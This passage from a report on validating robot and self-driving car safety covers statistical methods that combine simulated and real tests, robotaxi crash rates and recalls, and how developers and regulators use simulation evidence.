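where F is the real result, n the number of paired runs, k the number of additional simulated runs and ρ the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 81 per cent and a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9 per cent. The track illustration implies a correlation of about 0.29.

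Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. Their version, SureSim, is described in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The table shows their results alongside those of Luo and colleagues.

| Machine and measure | Paired tests | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions, closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real drives |
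| Arm trained on one task, score | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Arm with a general policy, four starting positions, score | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Arm with a general policy, three easier positions, score | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

The driving result is the most impressive, but it concerns distances to other vehicles rather than crashes. Luo and colleagues rebuilt each recorded drive in a simulator and ran the same driving policy there. On an uneventful drive, the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path and so kept almost the same distance from other vehicles. The correlation between simulated and real distances could be much lower in the seconds before a crash. The researchers limit their method to average performance and leave measures of rare, severe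 outcomes to future work.

For the four-legged robot, training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command raised the correlation to 0.62. The reported benefit was equivalent to running 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the network. With those included, the variance fell by only 6 per cent.

Badithela and colleagues collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from one photograph. They took the additional simulated objects from a library, so the two sets had only approximately the same mix of objects. For the arm trained on one task, combining 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation with 700 tested only in simulation gave a 90 per cent confidence interval 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval from real tests alone was 0.187 wide.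 They also tried control variates in a test with a known true average and found that the confidence intervals could become unreliable as they added simulated runs. SureSim's intervals are wider than those from control variates but remain valid for small samples.

SureSim's unsuccessful test is the most relevant to reliable agents. The general policy had trouble with one of the four starting positions. Without that position, the policy did better, but the simulation no longer predicted the small differences that remained, and no version of SureSim beat real tests alone. The simulator had mainly helped by distinguishing an easy position from a hard one.

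The problem is much worse if real failures are too rare to observe. Suppose a robot fails once in 100,000 real runs and the tester makes 1,000 paired runs. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the real runs fails. The estimate then stays close to the simulated rate, whether or not that rate is right. Even if the tester sees no missed failures in 1,000 pairs, their true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, which is 300 times the robot's true failure rate.

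In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) point out that both importance sampling and correction methods work best with a simulator that closely matches reality. They propose an alternative that can use inaccurate simulators, as long as they have some predictive power. Before each real test, a bank of randomly varied simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average. The more confident the prediction, the more weight the real result gets. They prove that this weighting improves on a plain average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. But the final estimate is still a weighted average of real results, so if no real run fails, the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the weights.

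A tester can instead use runs on an easier-to-test system, such as a simulator, to decide where real failures are likely. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) estimates how the target system would perform in each small region of cases, using control variates to combine results from the easier system with a few from the target. Testing where these estimates predict failure should find more real failures per test. But the tests are then no longer a random sample, so the tester has to weight the results to get a failure rate.

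### Crash rates on the road

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles to provide real-world rates for common crashes. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's total of about 64 crashes is enough to put its true rate between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence.

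The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers counts only crashes serious enough to report to the police. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) says these were 22 per cent of 736 crashes and warns that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated cars than for human drivers. The crashes happened from 2021 to 2024, so the rate describes older software on the roads Waymo used then. The comparison is strong evidence that those cars had fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers, but 50 million miles are far too few to compare death rates.

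Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. By February 2026, its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 34,000 to one per 105,000 miles. Comparing this rate with Waymo's 1.28 per million would be unfair to Tesla, because the 14 crashes include very minor contacts, one of them reportedly at 2 miles per hour. But for most of the miles, a safety monitor on board could stop the car, and nobody knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

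In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covered every crash that the IIHS would count, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the crash rate was below about 8 per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as the human drivers in the IIHS comparison would have had a 21 per cent chance of recording no crashes over that distance. More recently, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, read federal crash reports as showing that Tesla's robotaxi crashes had grown faster than its mileage. The newsletter is openly critical of Tesla, so its reading needs an independent check.

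None of these accounts includes a crash rate that Waymo or Tesla had predicted from simulation, so they can't show whether such a forecast would have been right. A forecast for ordinary crashes would be easy to check. A count of 64 crashes gives the rate to within about 25 per cent, so 50 million miles of driving would be enough to show that a forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

### Failures that led to recalls

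Recalls give more detail than crash rates about what went wrong. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that in late 2025 the Austin school district listed 19 times Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software in November and then filed a recall, but the district said at least five of the violations came after the update. A year later the problem was still under investigation. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a new inquiry by the US road safety agency NHTSA into nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the violations had come after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

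In April 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down for standing water on higher-speed roads and then drive into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) traces the recall to a car that entered a flooded road in San Antonio. Slowing down suggests that the software had detected something unusual, so the fault may have been in how it responded.

Waymo has issued two recalls because of roadworks. In June, it recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It resumed freeway service in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* lists eight incidents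 involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of them while it worked on a remedy.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over an accident on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car had correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. In that situation, a car has to keep following an instruction from someone it can no longer see. A simulated test would reveal the fault only if it included an officer giving hand signals and an obstruction that hid the officer after the car had stopped.

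The accounts of these recalls don't describe the tests Waymo ran before release, so an outsider can't tell whether the tests omitted a situation, included it too rarely, or included it in a form the car could handle. The failures that returned after a fix are more informative. Waymo considered its evidence good enough to announce the school-bus remedy and to resume freeway driving, and both times the evidence turned out to be too favourable.

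None of the 11 closed-lane incidents led to a collision, so a failure rate that counts only collisions would have excluded them all, even though California's regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The incidents were also rare. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in the spring. If it provided as many in the autumn, there was about one incident per 260,000 trips. A tester simulating trips drawn at random from the same mix of trips would need about 780,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one incident.

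In the CARLA simulation benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues, learned drivers had failed at roadworks when familiar cones or signs were missing. Those were research systems, not Waymo's, so the similarity isn't a confirmed prediction. It does suggest that simulated tests can help identify situations to check on the road, even when they can't predict how often a car will fail there.

### Falls per hour of work

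Calculating a comparable rate for humanoids would require a count of falls or injuries, the hours the robots worked, and a fixed definition of a fall. The physical trials by Fu, Hu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues don't provide a usable rate, because failures after kicks or on difficult ground can't be converted into falls per hour of ordinary work.

The mix error makes it equally hard to estimate a real failure rate from the simulated figures. Belli and colleagues' simulated G1 fell in 2.1 per cent of 30-second runs, equivalent to two or three falls an hour. But the commands in those runs included sprints, sidesteps and fast turns, and a robot that carries boxes at walking pace would presumably fall far less often. To calculate its rate, a developer would need to record how often the robot receives each kind of command at work and how often it falls under each. The number of injuries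 would also depend on how often people stand within reach of a falling robot, which none of these simulations includes.

### What developers and regulators accept

Companies release driving software without waiting for a reliable forecast of its crash rate. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test such software, at nine companies in six countries. The companies combine evidence on whether the car meets requirements set before testing, how many scenarios the tests covered, how the car did in certification tests, and how its record compares with that of human drivers. One interviewee described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target. Two said they rely partly on experience when the data are inconclusive, and two said that time and resources also affect how much they test.

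The interviewees consider a simulator good enough for some purposes but not for others. A simulation adequate for testing a car's planning may be useless for testing its cameras, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. One interviewee pointed out that a neural network can behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on the car's own computer, so even a perfect simulator could give the wrong failure rate if it ran the original network.

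They had no established way to decide when scenarios are realistic or complete enough, and no agreed definition of "safe enough". The sample is small, and seven of the nine participants were people the researchers knew or contacts from earlier collaborations. But engineers elsewhere have the same concern. In Song, Nouri and colleagues' study of one large carmaker, practitioners rated 12 open questions about testing. How to validate a simulation and manage the reality gap came third, with 4.2 out of 5, behind two questions about end-to-end driving systems.

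Mileage targets can build confidence without testing much, even over millions of simulated or real miles. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of a car whose speed and distance from a green light let it drive through without changing anything. Its success doesn't show whether it noticed the light.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulated tests if they can show that the simulation is credible. They have to address five properties, which UN guidelines on automated driving also use: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. This includes comparing the simulation with physical tests. The required accuracy depends on what the simulation is for.

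Such a comparison can show that the simulated car brakes and turns like the real one, but not that the two have the same failure rate. It covers only the situations that the manufacturer tested, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a closer match doesn't guarantee the same verdicts. In the United States, regulators acted against Waymo in 2025 and 2026 after events on the road, so they relied more on crash reports, complaints and video than on any forecast.

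### Comparing two versions instead

Many developers have a more modest question: is the new version of the software safer than the old one? The simulator may be able to answer it even if both simulated failure rates are wrong. For two versions A and B,

real difference = simulated difference + (error for A − error for B),

where each error is the real failure rate minus the simulated one. If the simulator underestimates both rates by the same amount, the errors cancel. If it underestimates both by the same factor, the size of the difference is wrong but the order is right.

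Running both versions on the same cases also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the versions get different results in 60 of 100,000 cases, with only A failing in 45 and only B failing in 15. If they were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries, so the tester can be confident that B is better in simulation. Engineers can then run those 60 cases on a track to see whether B is also better there. *CoCoMagic*, one of the methods that Song, Nouri and colleagues showed to the carmaker's staff, searches for such cases. It alters driving scenarios to find those in which the two versions differ most in how they break a set of rules. The staff thought it could help them check whether new versions had lost abilities.

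The errors cancel only if the simulator is wrong about both versions in the same way, and the evidence on this is mixed. Badithela and colleagues cite several studies of robot arms in which simulated rankings matched real ones well. Zhang and colleagues' two humanoid controllers also ranked in the same order in simulation and on physical terrain.

Simulation got other comparisons wrong. Cha and colleagues' large simulated tests ranked two of their training methods in the opposite order from physical tests on a gym mat. Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests with a small car are a clearer example. On the hard track, the modular driver did better in simulation, but the end-to-end driver did better in reality.

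These two drivers used different sensors, and the simulator had a different fault for each. Two versions of the same software usually have more in common, so the simulator's errors should be more similar across them. The comparison is therefore most trustworthy when engineers have changed something the simulator reproduces well, such as a rule for choosing when to merge. It is least trustworthy when they have retrained the part that interprets camera images, or when the new version has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated physics.

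Researchers are starting to check simulated rankings on a larger scale. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, describes a study that used a video-generating model as the simulator and compared the simulator's rankings of eight versions of a policy with results from more than 1,600 real trials on five two-handed tasks. The survey recommends checking the scores, rankings and types of failure separately, and repeating the checks whenever the simulator changes. Separate checks are needed because a simulator can rank two versions correctly but misrepresent why they fail.

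A company with a long road record could also forecast a new version's crash rate by comparing it with the old version in simulation. If the old version had 1.28 crashes per million miles on the road, and the new one crashes half as often in the same simulated cases, the forecast is 0.64 crashes per million miles. This assumes that the simulator is wrong by the same factor for both versions and that the cars keep driving on the same kinds of road. After the new version has driven 50 million miles on the road, about 32 crashes would mean that the forecast was right, while about 64 would mean that the new version was no safer there than the old one.
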